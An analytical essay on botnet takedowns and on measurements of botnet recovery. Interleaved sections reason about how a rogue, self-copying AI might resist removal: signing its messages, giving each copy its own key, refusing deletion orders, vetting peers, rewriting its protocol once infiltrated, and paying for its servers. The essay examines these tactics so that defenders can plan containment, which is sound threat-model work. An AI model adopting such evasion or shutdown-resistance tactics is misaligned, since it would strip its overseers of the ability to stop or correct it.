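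Kimwolf's operators also learned from the attempts to stop them. Clubic's *Kimwolf, le botnet qui cible votre TV, mais aussi votre box internet* explains that they signed their commands cryptographically, so defenders who captured a server still couldn't give orders to the infected machines. Police would therefore need the signing key to send a removal command like the one used against Emotet. In December 2025 the operators moved their list of server addresses to a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, where no registrar can suspend a name. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that the developers had added a backup address on the anonymity network Tor to a later version because of the December takedown attempts.

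The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes the seizure on 19 March 2026 of domains and virtual servers belonging to the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets, while Canadian and German police acted against the suspected operators. Together the four botnets had infected more than three million devices. Aisuru alone had issued over 200,000 attack commands, and some of the attacks reached a record of about 30 terabits per second. The stated aim was to disrupt the botnets' communications, prevent further infections, and limit or eliminate their ability to attack, but nobody announced a clean-up of the devices already infected.

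### The months after March 2026

In the weeks before the seizure, Bitsight logged about 1,559 attack commands a day from Aisuru. On 19 March the number fell to zero. The operators tried to recover, and in the week of 24 March they put up 123 server addresses that Bitsight had never seen before. But the domain that infected devices used to find those addresses stopped working around 27 March, after its Russian registrar suspended it. Bitsight detected the botnet again on 15 April, on a new domain. The botnet then averaged 521 commands a day, a third of the old rate, with outages lasting several days.

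After the takedown, Aisuru's operators became less stealthy, running the botnet from roughly one server at a time for months. The business was smaller, and perhaps no longer worth much effort. By July Bitsight saw no attack commands, but the operators had begun to use infected devices to scan home networks and install software that rents out the owner's internet connection. That software finds its servers through the blockchain.

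Kimwolf was doing the same kind of scanning on 7 July, seven weeks after Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and operating it. Investigators had linked him to the botnet through internet addresses, account details, payments and messages, and KrebsOnSecurity notes that he did little to keep his real identity separate. He has not been convicted. If he was the operator, someone else had access to the controls or took them over.

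On 25 March, six days after the seizures, researchers at the Chinese security laboratory XLab captured a variant of JackSkid that developed into a successor botnet named Dysphoria. XLab's *Botnet Rising Star* (2026) estimates its size in July at over 200,000 machines, and by August Shadowserver's *Dysphoria Botnet Special Report* (2026) listed about 296,000. Dysphoria uses blockchain names from two systems and turns some of its victims into relays that hide the real command servers, so defenders would find it harder to take down than the botnets it replaced, but it is only about a tenth of their combined size. In August, Poireault's *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (2026) described another botnet built on Mirai's code.

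It is harder to tell whether attacks fell overall. Cloudflare (2026), which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, recorded 130 attacks above one terabit per second in the first quarter of the year and 805 in the second, and total attack traffic peaked in April, the month after the takedown. In the third quarter, the number of very large attacks dropped to 251. Cloudflare suggests that the March operation may explain this drop, but it came a quarter late, after a sixfold rise, and still left nearly twice the first-quarter number. An April police action that took down 53 domains used by DDoS-for-hire services may also have contributed. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million smaller attacks in the third quarter, about three times as many as a year earlier.

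The kind of attack also changed. SiliconANGLE reports that Mirai's share of attacks halved between the first and second quarters. Attackers turned to reflection, which needs fewer infected devices. They send forged requests to ordinary servers, which flood the victim with replies. The takedown may therefore have hurt the botnets while their customers switched to buying other kinds of attack.

Figures from other companies are inconclusive. *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the German firm Link11 saw 42% fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026, but that their intensity reached a record high. The Russian firm StormWall saw no improvement in Russia (CNews, *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками*, 2026). Each company mainly sees attacks on its own customers.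 The supply of vulnerable devices hasn't run out. In November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled another botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes, which KrebsOnSecurity says came with the malicious software already installed.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often takedowns succeed. Police choose large and harmful botnets as targets and publicise operations on the day they succeed, while researchers write more about botnets that return than about those that don't. Necurs is an example of the outcome researchers write less about. It had gone silent and come back before, but it largely disappeared after Microsoft and Bitsight led a takedown in March 2020, according to Dark Reading's *In the Fight Against Cybercrime, Takedowns Are Only Temporary*.

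### Servers, operators and a rogue AI

An Emotet infection could do nothing without its servers, but a copy of a capable AI could still look for money and another machine after defenders had cut it off from every other copy. Seizing a command server would therefore disrupt coordination but leave the copies working. In that respect, a population of AI copies would be more like a peer-to-peer botnet such as Sality.

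Some AI populations would still have a central point. For agents that rely on a model hosted by a company, that point is the company. Copies that run their own weights have no central point, but they do have suppliers. For these copies, the fight against spam is a better precedent than the server seizures. According to Dark Reading, researchers found in 2011 that about a dozen banks handled 95% of the revenue from products advertised by spam, which let financial authorities hurt many criminal groups at once. The companies that rent out hardware for large models could be a similar bottleneck if they can tell which customers are rogue copies.

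Arresting a botnet's operators has no good equivalent for a rogue AI. Police can arrest whoever released the AI, but that would not stop the copies already running. In the botnet cases, the people who escaped arrest rebuilt the networks, and a rogue AI would act as both those people and the infected machines. It might also run an ordinary botnet of cameras and television boxes to earn money and disguise its traffic, while its own copies ran on a few large servers elsewhere. Defenders could take down such a botnet with the usual methods, but the AI could build another, perhaps much faster than Emotet's gang, which took ten months. Kimwolf's operators are a more worrying comparison because they replaced servers in hours.

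A criminal in a country that tolerates him needs only a laptop and can wait for years on his savings. A rogue AI in his place needs expensive hardware for as long as it is active, so if the police find all of that hardware, they have stopped it more thoroughly than an arrest stops a gang. Only stored copies of the weights then remain, and somebody has to start them. Emotet returned with help from TrickBot's gang, and a person who wanted the AI back, or who thought he could control it this time, might help it in the same way. Very many people could do this with an open-weight model, as they could with Mirai once its code was public, although a fresh copy of the original model would not necessarily behave like the rogue one.

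Whether a removal order would work on a rogue AI depends on how its copies authenticate messages. Computers infected with Emotet installed the police file because it came from the right server. Copies of an AI could instead sign their messages, as Kimwolf's operators did, but some copies would have to hold the signing key. If only a few held it, defenders could focus on finding those few. If every copy held the same key, defenders would get it with the first copy they captured. The AI could instead give each copy its own key, or have copies judge every message on its merits and refuse any instruction to delete themselves. Defenders would then have to deceive the copies one at a time, though the same trick might work on many of them.

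## Case reports: takedowns of peer-to-peer botnets

A peer-to-peer botnet keeps running when police seize any one of its machines. Each infected computer keeps a list of other infected computers, its peer list, and regularly checks some of them for new orders. The operator only has to give an order to a few machines, and it spreads from there to the rest. This kind of botnet most closely resembles the leaderless guerrilla of the reversed analogy. Defenders have still broken several of these networks, including GameOver Zeus in 2014 and, on 31 August 2026, Sality, which first appeared in 2003.

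### Joining the network

An operator can sign orders, as Kimwolf's operators did, but checking which machines belong to the network is much harder. In *SoK*, a 2013 study of the peer-to-peer botnets then active, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues argue that secure authentication would need a central authority, which conflicts with these networks' decentralised design. Defenders can therefore analyse the malware to learn its protocol, then connect a machine of their own that the infected machines treat as another member.

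Defenders next map the network. A program called a crawler gets one machine's peer list, contacts the machines on it to get theirs, and so on. It misses many infected computers because most sit behind home routers or firewalls that block incoming connections. Defenders find more by getting a fake peer onto many lists and waiting for the hidden machines to connect to it. In one day in November 2012, crawling the larger of Sality's two networks found about 22,000 internet addresses, while a fake peer received connections from about 912,000, roughly 40 times as many.

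Defenders then replace the addresses on the peer lists with those of their own sinkholes. Once every list contains only sinkholes, the operator's orders can't spread through the network. Defenders could also fill the lists with dead addresses, which splits the network into isolated pieces, but they would lose sight of the infected machines and could no longer warn the owners. The attack has to reach nearly the whole network and block any backup channel. When Rossow and colleagues isolated single machines in live botnets, the ones that accepted incoming connections soon recovered, because other infected machines still had their addresses and connected to them.

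The study found all the botnets vulnerable to at least one form of attack. It rated GameOver Zeus and Sality as the difficult ones.

### GameOver Zeus

Zeus was a family of programs for stealing bank passwords. Security companies had learned to track and block its command servers, and a private peer-to-peer version appeared in September 2011, apparently in response (Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues, *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here*). The gang that ran it specialised in company bank accounts. *Gameover Zeus*, a 2015 talk by Sandee, Werner and Peterson, who worked on the investigation, put individual losses at between $10,000 and $6.9 million. American authorities estimated the total at more than $100 million.

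The gang built the network in layers. Infected machines exchanged lists of peers, and passed on new settings every day and a new version of the program every week. Some also served as proxies, relaying stolen data and orders between the other machines and another layer of servers, which hid the gang's own. If a machine received no update for seven days, it tried a set of fixed addresses. If those failed too, it calculated a list of 1,000 internet domains, different each week, and tried them at random. The gang could register a few of these domains to recover machines that had lost all their peers.

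The investigators attacked all the layers at once around the beginning of June 2014. They replaced the entries on peer lists with sinkholes. The proxies took more work because each machine kept a ranked list of up to 20 and switched only when its current one stopped responding. Internet providers had to cut off the real proxies before the machines would switch to the false ones.

To cut off the backup channel, investigators reproduced the calculation that generated its domain names, which gave them every future name. Domain registries, some voluntarily and others under court order, redirected the names to the investigators' server. A Russian registry ran the names ending in .ru, so the American court ordered internet providers to block connections to those instead.

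The court order named a defendant, Evgeniy Bogachev. Investigators had noticed that somebody used the same internet address to log in to a personal account in his name and to the top administrator's account on the gang's management website. Identifying him gave prosecutors somebody to charge and may have made rebuilding less attractive to him and his partners, but it had no effect on the infected machines. He was in Russia, and nobody has arrested him.

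In July 2014, about six weeks after the operation, researchers found a new version of the botnet spreading through spam. The gang, or whoever had its code, had been able to start again, as Emotet's operators later did. But the new version had dropped the peer-to-peer layer, the part of the original design that was hardest to attack, and found its servers through generated domain names alone. This made it easier to disrupt, and it never came near the old network's size.

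### Kelihos

The operators of Kelihos, a spam botnet that appeared in late 2010, put more effort into replacing their network than defending it. Each infected machine kept a list of peers, gave priority to the most recently reported ones, and accepted whole new lists from unknown machines. Defenders could therefore overwrite a machine's list with false entries, which it then passed on to others. They did this to the first version in September 2011 and to the second in March 2012. A new version was spreading within a day of the second takedown.

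In *Anatomy of a Massive P2P Botnet Takedown*, Andriesse calls the strategy "disposable botnets". The third version used effectively the same protocol as the first two and had the same weakness. But its operators often changed details of the protocol and encryption, so defenders had to track it closely to be ready for another takedown attempt.

Kelihos ended in 2017. Spanish police arrested its Russian operator, Peter Levashov, while he was on holiday in Barcelona, and defenders poisoned the botnet's peer lists again. With Levashov in custody, nobody built a replacement.

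### Why Sality lasted

Sality began in 2003 as a centrally controlled program. A leaderless, peer-to-peer version appeared in early 2008 and was in use for the last eighteen of the botnet's 23 years. According to a Europol statement reported in The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026), the botnet gave its operator access to up to a million infected machines at its peak. Investigators have linked more than 11 million internet addresses to it. CyberScoop's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* reports this as 11 million devices, but one machine can use many addresses.

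Sality needed little attention from its operator. It attached itself to ordinary program files and spread when people copied those files over a shared network or on a USB stick. *Peer Pressure* (2026), by CrowdStrike, the security company that led the technical side of the takedown, explains that new infections therefore kept appearing without any spam campaign. The peer-to-peer network distributed web addresses from which infected machines downloaded further malicious software. Sality itself could only install this software, which the operator used to steal passwords, send spam and attack websites.

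The peer lists were also hard to poison. Every 40 minutes, each machine checked whether the peers on its list still answered, raising the reputation of those that answered correctly and lowering that of the rest. It would overwrite only entries with a low reputation. Rossow and colleagues got their own fake peers a high reputation by following the protocol, but removing the genuine peers was harder. They found a way to do it on machines they could contact directly, but not on the majority, which were behind routers and firewalls. They concluded that the design was "extremely resilient to sinkholing".

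Sality didn't bring in much money, which may have protected it as well. For its last eight years it mainly distributed EggJagger, a program that replaces cryptocurrency addresses on the clipboard with the operator's, so that victims send their payments to the operator. CrowdStrike estimates that EggJagger stole cryptocurrency worth at least 12.1 million roubles, about $150,000, at the time of the thefts. If the operator never spent any of it, it was worth 147 million roubles at its peak in January 2025. Other software may have earned more. One person could live on sums like these while the network more or less ran itself, and police had criminals to chase who caused far larger losses.

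### The operation of August 2026

The disruption used the same general method as the GameOver Zeus and Kelihos operations. The defenders began with what CrowdStrike calls super peers, the publicly reachable machines that formed the backbone of the network. They manipulated the regular checks so that infected machines removed genuine super peers from their lists, and then added sinkholes in their place. They couldn't contact machines behind routers and firewalls, so they waited for each one to contact a sinkhole during its routine checks and then emptied its list. The operator would have seen machines disappear from the network without seeing why.

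Police meanwhile targeted the sites from which Sality-infected machines downloaded software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, American agencies seized domains in the United States linked to the botnet, while Bulgarian, Hungarian and Romanian authorities acted against others in Europe.

Sality was vulnerable because its operator could not repair it. A new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same program files, so it would have split the botnet instead of upgrading it. A similar split already existed between Sality's two separate peer-to-peer networks, known as versions 3 and 4. Version 4 fixed a serious flaw in how machines downloaded files, but in November 2012, years after both networks had started, it still accounted for only about a tenth of the addresses. Defenders who studied the protocol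 in 2012 could therefore count on encountering it again in 2026.

Disrupting Sality was still difficult. CrowdStrike's Tillmann Werner called it the company's most complex botnet takeover, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. Werner also co-wrote the 2013 study and the GameOver Zeus talk. Few people appear in these cases, so a shortage of specialists may have limited what defenders could do.

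### What remained

More than 15,000 machines were still connected to Sality when the operation began. Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti*, a Czech security column, cites CrowdStrike data showing more than 33,000 infected systems earlier in the year. The two figures may cover different periods. By either figure, the botnet had shrunk by well over 90% from its peak size before anyone broke the network.

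Nobody has fully explained that decline, but people throw away old computers, and newer ones are better protected. In the simple growth model, the removal rate had been slightly higher than the spread rate for years. If a million machines shrank to 15,000 between late 2012 and August 2026, the population halved about every two and a quarter years. At that pace, getting down to a single machine would have taken until the late 2050s.

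The operation left Sality on the infected computers, and any software Sality had installed there still works. A copy of EggJagger could go on diverting payments to the operator. Shadowserver, a nonprofit that collects data on infected machines, is notifying the owners through internet providers and national response teams. This is slow, and some owners have had an infected computer for years without noticing.

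The leftover software is also the most likely way for the botnet to come back. Rossow and colleagues had warned that an operator might recover Sality through programs it had already installed, if any of them could download files on their own. CrowdStrike thinks the botnet cannot be recovered, according to CyberScoop, but The Record says it is unclear whether the operator could rebuild it. CrowdStrike believes the group works from Bashkortostan, a region of Russia. By early December 2026, the authorities had not named anyone, and no arrest or comeback had become public.

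Another worm, Retadup, shows that a few surviving copies can matter years after a takedown. In 2019 French police took control of its servers and sent an order that removed it from more than 850,000 machines, but copies survived on USB sticks. *Побежденный семь лет назад червь Retadup снова заражает устройства в России* (CNews, 2026) reports that unknown criminals registered the old server domains again in 2024, so a copy on an old stick receives orders again when somebody plugs it in. The security company Kaspersky blocked about 15,000 such attacks in the first nine months of 2026. Retadup depended on central servers, and old domain names are easy to buy. A stored copy of a peer-to-peer program is harder to revive because it has to find a live peer at one of the addresses saved in it.

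### Two readings of Sality

Someone who accepts the reversed analogy can argue from Sality's history that an AI that planned its own defence should be even harder to remove. Sality had no intelligence and its protocol never changed, yet it ran a leaderless network for eighteen years. Its opponents included the FBI, Europol and leading botnet researchers, several of whom had studied it and published its weaknesses by 2013. They took another thirteen years to cut it off, and they still have not cleaned the infected machines or caught the operator.

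This assumes that defenders were trying hard for all those years, and there is little sign that they were. Europol dates its support for work against Sality to 2017, and the partners held weekly calls only in the final weeks. GameOver Zeus had more layers than Sality, a backup channel and a well-organised gang that could send out new software every week, but it was stealing millions of dollars at a time and lasted less than three years. Age is also a poor measure of how hard a botnet is to remove. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived peer-to-peer botnets in the 2013 study, which nevertheless found it fairly straightforward to sinkhole.

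Sality's survival didn't bring it much power either. In February 2011, according to the Caraota Digital column *El virus que sobrevivió al futuro* (2026), it used about three million addresses to quietly scan nearly the whole public internet for telephone servers over twelve days. Few criminals have had such a tool, yet the three attacks on websites that CrowdStrike singles out hit a financial forum in 2016, a Ukrainian forum discussing the Russian offensive against Kharkiv in 2022, and a cryptocurrency exchange in 2023, perhaps over a personal grudge. An operator with larger aims might have done much more, so the case is weak evidence about what an ambitious AI would achieve. It does show that a hidden network can last for decades without gaining much power.

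A rogue AI that did no more harm than Sality might be left alone for as long, but it would also have to run on the income from such low-harm activity. At two dollars an hour for each chip, $150,000 rents one eight-chip server for about thirteen months.

### Software that notices the intrusion

The method that worked on Sality depended on a protocol that could not change. A rogue AI might notice unknown peers replacing its familiar ones and could rewrite the protocol the same day.

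A rogue AI could also require its copies to prove membership. The objection that authentication needs a central authority is weaker when an existing copy sets up every new one, because the older copy can issue the new one a signed certificate. Answering correctly was enough to join Sality, but defenders would then have to capture a working copy and use its certificate. Other copies might test the captured one by asking it to do something police could not lawfully do, such as break into a stranger's computer.

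These precautions have drawbacks. A copy that defenders have captured still receives each protocol change until the other copies expel it. Making expulsion difficult lets captured copies stay, but making it easy lets defenders use a few of them to accuse genuine copies. If the AI's copies never contacted one another, there would be no network to map, but they couldn't warn each other or share money.

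GameOver Zeus and Kelihos are better guides here than Sality, because the people who ran them did respond. GameOver Zeus machines automatically blocked any address that contacted them too often, and the gang could replace its software within a week. The defenders prepared for this and seized all the channels at once, so the gang had no way to send out a repair. A surprise attack like this might also work against an AI, unless the AI had foreseen it and given its copies instructions for it. Kelihos is a more discouraging precedent. Its operators released a changed version within a day, and defenders stopped the cycle only by arresting the man in charge.

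So an adaptive AI would favour the first reading for the network itself. But its copies could keep working without the network, so the list of addresses would be the more useful result of infiltrating it. Sality's last 15,000 machines were mostly computers that nobody was looking after, and warning their owners one by one is hard work for little gain. A similar number of copies of a leading model, each on its own eight-chip server, would occupy several billion dollars' worth of hardware. Defenders who had the addresses could ask the owners to switch the servers off.

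## Measurements of what happens after a takedown

Case reports show that botnets can return after a takedown, but they give little evidence of how often or how fast this happens. Several research groups have therefore tracked one quantity for months or years around a takedown, such as visits to seized websites, the number of attacks, or the number of infected machines still requesting commands. The results depend heavily on which quantity they tracked. Attacks can return to normal within six weeks even though the seized sites have lost most of their visitors, and infected machines can remain for years after their operators have given up.

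### Domains that defenders missed

Defenders sometimes fail to cut a botnet off because they don't know all its domains. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) described a program that looks for the missing ones. It used a log of domain lookups at a large North American internet provider, which recorded the server each domain pointed to on a given day. The program started from the domains defenders had targeted and listed every other domain that had pointed to the same servers in the week before the takedown. It then picked out those that known malicious software contacted and those with a bad reputation score. It also ran samples of the botnet's software while simulating a failure of the command servers, to test how the software would respond.

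The researchers tested the program on three operations led by Microsoft. For each, they divided the median daily lookups of the domains they had found by the median for the domains Microsoft had acted against. A ratio well above one suggests that defenders left busy domains working.

| Operation | Domains that known malware contacts | Domains with a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
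| Zeus, March 2012 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 3322.org, September 2012 | 13.8 | 19.0 |

The Kelihos takedown reached nearly all the domains the malware was known to use, but the malware also had a peer-to-peer fallback, which may have helped the botnet return. The group of domains with bad reputations included a busy malicious domain on the same servers as the Kelihos domains, which the researchers could not tie to Kelihos. In the Zeus case, Microsoft redirected more domains than the court order listed, some before the date in the order, and interfered with another defender's sinkhole.

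The 3322.org operation missed the most. Microsoft took over the name service for the whole domain and sinkholed the subdomains it judged malicious. The malicious subdomains it overlooked kept working because the new name service still resolved them.

Seizing every domain on the same servers would have closed these gaps, but in the Zeus case only about 3% of those domains had a bad reputation or turned up when the researchers ran the malware. Many of the others probably belonged to people who had nothing to do with Zeus, and they would have lost their domains too.

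Nadji and colleagues also examined 45 botnets that were active in April 2013. They judged that defenders could probably disable 42 of them by targeting their domains alone, because the software had no peer-to-peer fallback and no way to generate new domains. This is a forecast, and operators could have added a fallback after seeing other botnets taken down. The lookup counts only roughly indicate the number of victims, since computers and internet providers store recent answers and reuse them instead of repeating each lookup.

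### Three malware operations in 2015 and 2016

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) studied how operators behaved in the year around a takedown. It used records from the security company Symantec of files downloaded by 12 million of its customers between October 2015 and September 2016. It sampled one day a week, for a total of 81.5 million downloads, and followed three kinds of malicious software.

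Dridex stole bank logins. Police arrested one of its operators in August 2015, and authorities ran two sinkhole operations against it that autumn. The number of servers distributing Dridex rose throughout the second, 60-day operation and kept rising until about the end of February 2016. The servers were in up to 35 countries at once. Then the number fell about as quickly as it had risen, and nobody knows why. The operators may have expanded in retaliation, or to make up for servers they expected to lose. The sinkhole may also have affected only the servers that sent commands, while Dridex spread from different ones.

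Dorkbot, a worm that stole data and installed other malware, lost many of its servers after a sinkholing and seizure operation in December 2015. The loss was brief, and the number of Dorkbot downloads hardly changed. Its operators had already been moving from one main server to another, through Germany, Poland, France and the Netherlands, so they may have had spare servers ready.

Upatre was a small program used mainly to install Dyre, which was used for bank fraud. Russian police raided Dyre's operators in November 2015, and Upatre downloads fell sharply over the following weeks. Upatre's operators had relied on large email services to deliver the program, but in April 2016 they switched to a file-hosting site and batches of generated domains, 139 of them on a single day.

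These observations can't establish what the takedowns caused, because the study had no comparison group of similar botnets that the police had left alone, and its data began only weeks before the operations, or in Dridex's case after the first arrest. Its findings agree with an earlier analysis by Edwards and others, which modelled how much spam came from each internet provider. Ife and colleagues summarise that analysis as finding that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, and that those in which police seized equipment worked best in the long run.

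### Websites that sell attacks

Websites known as booters also sell denial-of-service attacks by subscription for a few dollars a month. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. In May 2023 American authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had lost a domain in the first wave.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used unusually good data on the results. The researchers hosted the warning page that the seized domains led to, so they could log its visitors. They also followed the booters' Telegram channels, where operators announced their new domains.

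| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | 20–40% fewer, for six weeks at most | No clear effect |

Sites that reopened after the first wave did so quickly, and most had almost the same look and name, but they had 80 to 90% fewer visits than before.

The researchers compared four sources on the number of attacks: two networks of decoy servers, alerts from the security company Netscout, and the totals that booters advertise on their own sites. All four showed a significant drop after the first wave. Netscout's weekly count of the type of attack that booters mostly sell fell from about 100,000 to 70,000. The takedown may not explain the whole drop, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four sources also showed a significant drop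 in December 2021, when there was no comparable takedown.

Victims got about six weeks of relief before attacks recovered, because the market replaced the booters it had lost. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves, and small new ones opened. Looking only at the seized booters would miss this recovery and make the operation seem a success.

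Some operators did not try again, and 23 booters stayed closed after the first wave. One operator offered the source code for sale, and another advertised for freelance programming work. The British police had also set up fake booters to identify and warn customers, which made people on hacking forums more afraid of arrest. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' summary for general readers, argues for repeating such operations to keep the market unstable. But repeated takedowns keep activity down only if each one comes before activity has recovered. The second wave came twenty weeks after the first, about fourteen weeks after attacks had returned to normal.

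### Conficker

Conficker shows what happens to infected machines when a botnet's operators permanently lose control of them. Conficker is a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself, and it appeared in November 2008. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just fixed, but two months later a third of all machines still lacked the fix. A second version also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. Conficker turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs and blocked security companies' websites, which made it hard to remove.

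Conficker, like GameOver Zeus after it, used generated domains to reach its operators. It generated 250 new ones a day, and defenders had to block them all. In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers, domain registries and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, formed the Conficker Working Group to do this.

The group mostly succeeded, but it made small mistakes twice in March, and the operators used them to send a new version to some of the machines. This version could pass updates from peer to peer. It also generated 50,000 domains a day under about a hundred endings, so the group then had to get registries around the world to cooperate every day. In April the operators used the new version to sell a fake antivirus program, which close to a million people bought for $50 to $100. Police in several countries arrested people connected with the fraud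 in 2011. The operators eventually abandoned Conficker, but the machines stayed infected, and the Working Group named clean-up as its biggest failure.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the group's sinkhole logs to measure how fast the infections disappeared in 62 countries between February 2009 and September 2014. Nobody was defending the botnet for most of that time, so the decline mainly reflects people cleaning or replacing their computers.

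The decline did not start when the operators lost control. The number of infected machines kept rising for almost two years and peaked around the end of 2010, because the worm didn't need orders to spread. It stopped growing when it ran short of unprotected computers. After the peak, the number in each country closely followed

H exp(−γ(t − t_P))

where H is the number at the peak, t is the time in weeks, t_P is the time of the peak, and γ is the rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009 per week, which means that the number fell by 37% a year and halved about every year and a half. In the slowest countries it fell by about 23% a year, and in the fastest by more than 50%.

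To stop a population that doubles every five days from growing, about 13% of it must be removed each day. Conficker shrank by about 0.13% a day. Some machines were still catching the worm, so owners were cleaning up faster than that figure suggests, but clearly still far too slowly to stop anything that spreads quickly.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to speed up clean-up. The centres collected data on infected machines, passed it to internet providers, and offered the owners help and free removal tools. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections disappeared faster in these countries than in others. Because so few countries had centres, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit, though probably not a large one.

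People involved in the German and Dutch programmes said that internet providers did receive the Conficker data. The providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer had an operator and seemed harmless. Ignoring it would have been risky, because a computer with Conficker is also open to other malware. The researchers compared sinkhole logs from late 2014 and found that about 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus also appeared in the Conficker logs. When they used a stricter day-by-day comparison, the overlap was 6%, which is still high for two rare infections.

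Nearly a million machines still had Conficker at the end of the study. In about 2015, Farsight Security reported that more than 700,000 infected addresses were routinely trying to reach the command servers. If the decline continued, about 3,000 infected machines would be left in late 2026 at the median rate, or about 40,000 at the rate of the slowest countries. The higher figure is more plausible because the machines that stay infected longest are mostly in the countries that clean up slowest.

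### Mozi

Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices, appeared in 2019. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent the infected devices an update that shut the malware down. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) monitored what was left of the botnet for ten months in 2025 and found about 12,500 infected devices on an average day, with no downward trend. Earlier studies had found between 10,000 and 20,000 a day in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022.

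Nobody seems to be running Mozi any more. The researchers saw no new versions of the software and no new orders, and the most recent flaw it exploited dates from 2022. Mozi survives because new infections replace the ones that end. Half of the observed infections lasted less than about ten hours, and the average was about two days. At that average, nearly 40% of the infected devices drop out every day. The true share is probably lower, because in this part of the study the researchers could detect a device only while it was attacking others. Even so, Mozi's spread and removal rates are evidently almost equal, and both are high.

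The supply of vulnerable devices can also grow. In September 2025 the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from 4 to more than 1,000, perhaps because somebody had connected a batch of old equipment. Mohammed and colleagues think that removing long-lived devices could do real damage to Mozi's connections. Only 83 devices stayed active for the whole period in which the researchers mapped the network, but 71% of the others had listed at least one of those 83 as a peer. Removing them might not stop the spread, though, because an infected device can attack its neighbours without any connection to the rest of the botnet.

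### Cutting off the owners

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when somebody makes the owners of infected devices act, which the Conficker and Mozi cases don't show. The study covered 220 customers of a medium-sized internet provider who had devices infected with Mirai. The provider quarantined some customers, so they could reach little more than a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. It sent others only an email and did not notify a control group.

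Within 14 days, 92% of the infections in the quarantined group had gone. Emailing customers made no measurable difference compared with doing nothing. In the control group and in two other networks where nobody warned the customers, between 58% and 74% of the infections disappeared anyway. Quarantine therefore left 8% of the devices infected instead of 26 to 42%.

Mirai is unusually easy to remove because it runs only in a device's memory, so restarting the device deletes it. This probably explains much of the recovery that happened without a warning. It may also explain why quarantine worked even for customers who misunderstood the problem and ran antivirus software on their PC when the infection was in a camera or a router. Some of them probably restarted the infected device too.

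Mirai can reinfect a restarted device if the owner hasn't changed its password or fixed the flaw that let Mirai in. When the researchers connected vulnerable devices in a laboratory, Mirai reinfected them within minutes. But only 5% of the customers who had removed Mirai were infected again in the next five months, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

Spread evenly over two weeks, the quarantined group's result is equivalent to removing about 16.5% of the remaining infections every day. That is more than a hundred times Conficker's rate of decline, and enough to shrink a population that would otherwise double every five days. The experiment was small and involved one provider and one easily removed program, so the same policy would probably have worked less well on Conficker. It is still the best evidence that determined clean-up can succeed. Providers could ignore the information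 national centres gave them, and customers could ignore the emails, but quarantined customers had to act to get their internet connection back.

### Counting infected machines

Estimates of a botnet's size often conflict. In October 2010 Dutch police announced that they had shut down Bredolab, a botnet they said had infected 30 million computers. An article from the Internet Governance Project, which studies internet policy, put the number at about 3 million. Microsoft's security software had detected at most 1.5 million infections since the start of 2009, and the article's estimate is double that to allow for computers Microsoft couldn't see. The police had shut down only the command servers, and within days other criminals had set up new ones and regained contact with the infected machines.

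The author suspected that the police had counted internet addresses for a month, found 3 million, and multiplied by the ten months the botnet had been in full operation. Many providers regularly give their customers new addresses, so one computer can be counted many times. Another botnet, Torpig, gave every infected machine its own identification number, so researchers could compare a count of addresses with a count of machines. Counting addresses could overstate the number of machines tenfold.

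Over a longer period the error can be much larger. Conficker's sinkhole recorded 120 million different addresses in 2013, although fewer than a million machines were still infected by the end of the study. The error also varies by country. German customers typically got a new address every day, while Dutch customers might keep one for months, so a weekly count made Germany look far worse than it was. Asghari and colleagues instead used the average number of addresses per hour, which misses computers that are switched off but allows a fair comparison of rates of decline.

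Counting addresses can also miss machines, because some providers put many customers behind one shared address. The Conficker study left out India for this reason. Counting identification numbers is more accurate, but it can count a device more than once, since a device that recovers from Mozi and is infected again gets a new number. The Mozi researchers saw about 350,000 numbers and addresses come and go in roughly four months, though only about 12,500 devices were infected on a typical day.

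Overestimating the number of infected machines can itself hinder clean-up. The Internet Governance Project's article argues that internet providers are more willing to help if they believe 3 million machines are infected than if they believe 30 million are, because people don't like to join an effort that seems hopeless.

### Which results apply to a rogue AI

How fast owners act would matter just as much with a rogue AI, but they would have different reasons for acting. Conficker was easy to ignore because it sat on old computers and, after 2009, did little that an owner would notice. The owner of a hijacked server would want the expensive hardware back, and the hosting company could switch it off without waiting for anyone to follow instructions. Clean-up of such machines should therefore look more like the quarantine experiment than like Conficker, though small models on home computers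 would be harder to clean up.

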